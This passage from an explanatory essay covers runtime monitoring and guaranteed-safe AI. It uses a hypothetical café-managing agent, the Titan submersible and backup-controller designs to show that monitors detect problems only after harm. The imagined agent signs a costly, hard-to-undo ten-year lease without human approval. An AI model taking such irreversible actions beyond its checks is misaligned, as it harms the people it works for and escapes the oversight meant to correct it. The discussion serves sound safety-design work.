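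Café sales would probably violate the assumption too, since a festival or a rainy week affects several days in a row. Han and Qu recommend reporting how often a monitor raises alarms on clean data. The owner could measure this by running the monitor for a few months before giving the agent any control. A monitor that always raises alarms would keep the agent in safe mode or lead the staff to ignore it.

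### When the alarm comes too late

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI, which proves an AI system safe relative to a world model, regard monitoring as a second safeguard. In the discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, one defender imagined a chess program verified against a learned model of the rules. If the model ever made a wrong prediction, the operators could shut the program down or switch it to a safe mode. Chess suits this approach unusually well because a single wrong prediction proves the model wrong, whereas a day of poor sales at the café proves very little.

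Ammann makes the general case for monitoring in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model will never be perfect, but a monitor can detect when observations depart from the model's predictions and switch to a more conservative policy. The safety proof holds only if the model is adequate, and the monitor checks that condition. A critic who had been offered co-authorship of the original Guaranteed Safe AI paper replied that monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection is fair against any claim of absolute safety, but Ammann claims only a guarantee that depends on the model being adequate.

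The harder objection is that the alarm comes after the action, because a monitor needs an outcome to compare with its forecast. If the café's agent signed the ten-year lease on the coach bay, the monitor would raise an alarm after the first day, when sales came in £200 below forecast. But the lease would still cost the café £150 a day, or about £550,000 over ten years. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, says that detection alone can't prevent harm and that a response must come while intervention is still feasible.

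Monitoring failed to prevent the loss of the submersible *Titan*. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, recounts how its operator, OceanGate, relied on sensors to warn of damage to the hull. In 2018 its director of marine operations objected that monitoring wasn't enough when the hull could fail within milliseconds. The sensors recorded a lasting change in strain after a loud bang in July 2022, but nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. The hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. The early warning failed because nobody knew what reading should stop the dives, a separate problem from the speed of collapse that the director had raised.

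Ammann's post describes a design that partly answers the objection about timing. An advanced controller may act only while the system stays in states from which a simpler backup controller could return it to safety. The verifier checks at least two steps ahead, and the backup takes over before the system can leave those states. This could stop the agent from signing the lease, provided the world model represents losing the coaches as harmful and hard to reverse.

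But if the model has no variable for coaches, it will classify the lease as recoverable, so the proof of recoverability will have the same gap as the original proof of safety. *Physical AI* warns of this kind of shared failure, in which one faulty model undermines both the permission to act and the fallback. For actions that are hard to undo, the owner therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as a person's approval for every long contract or a rule that allows only leases the café can cancel the next day.
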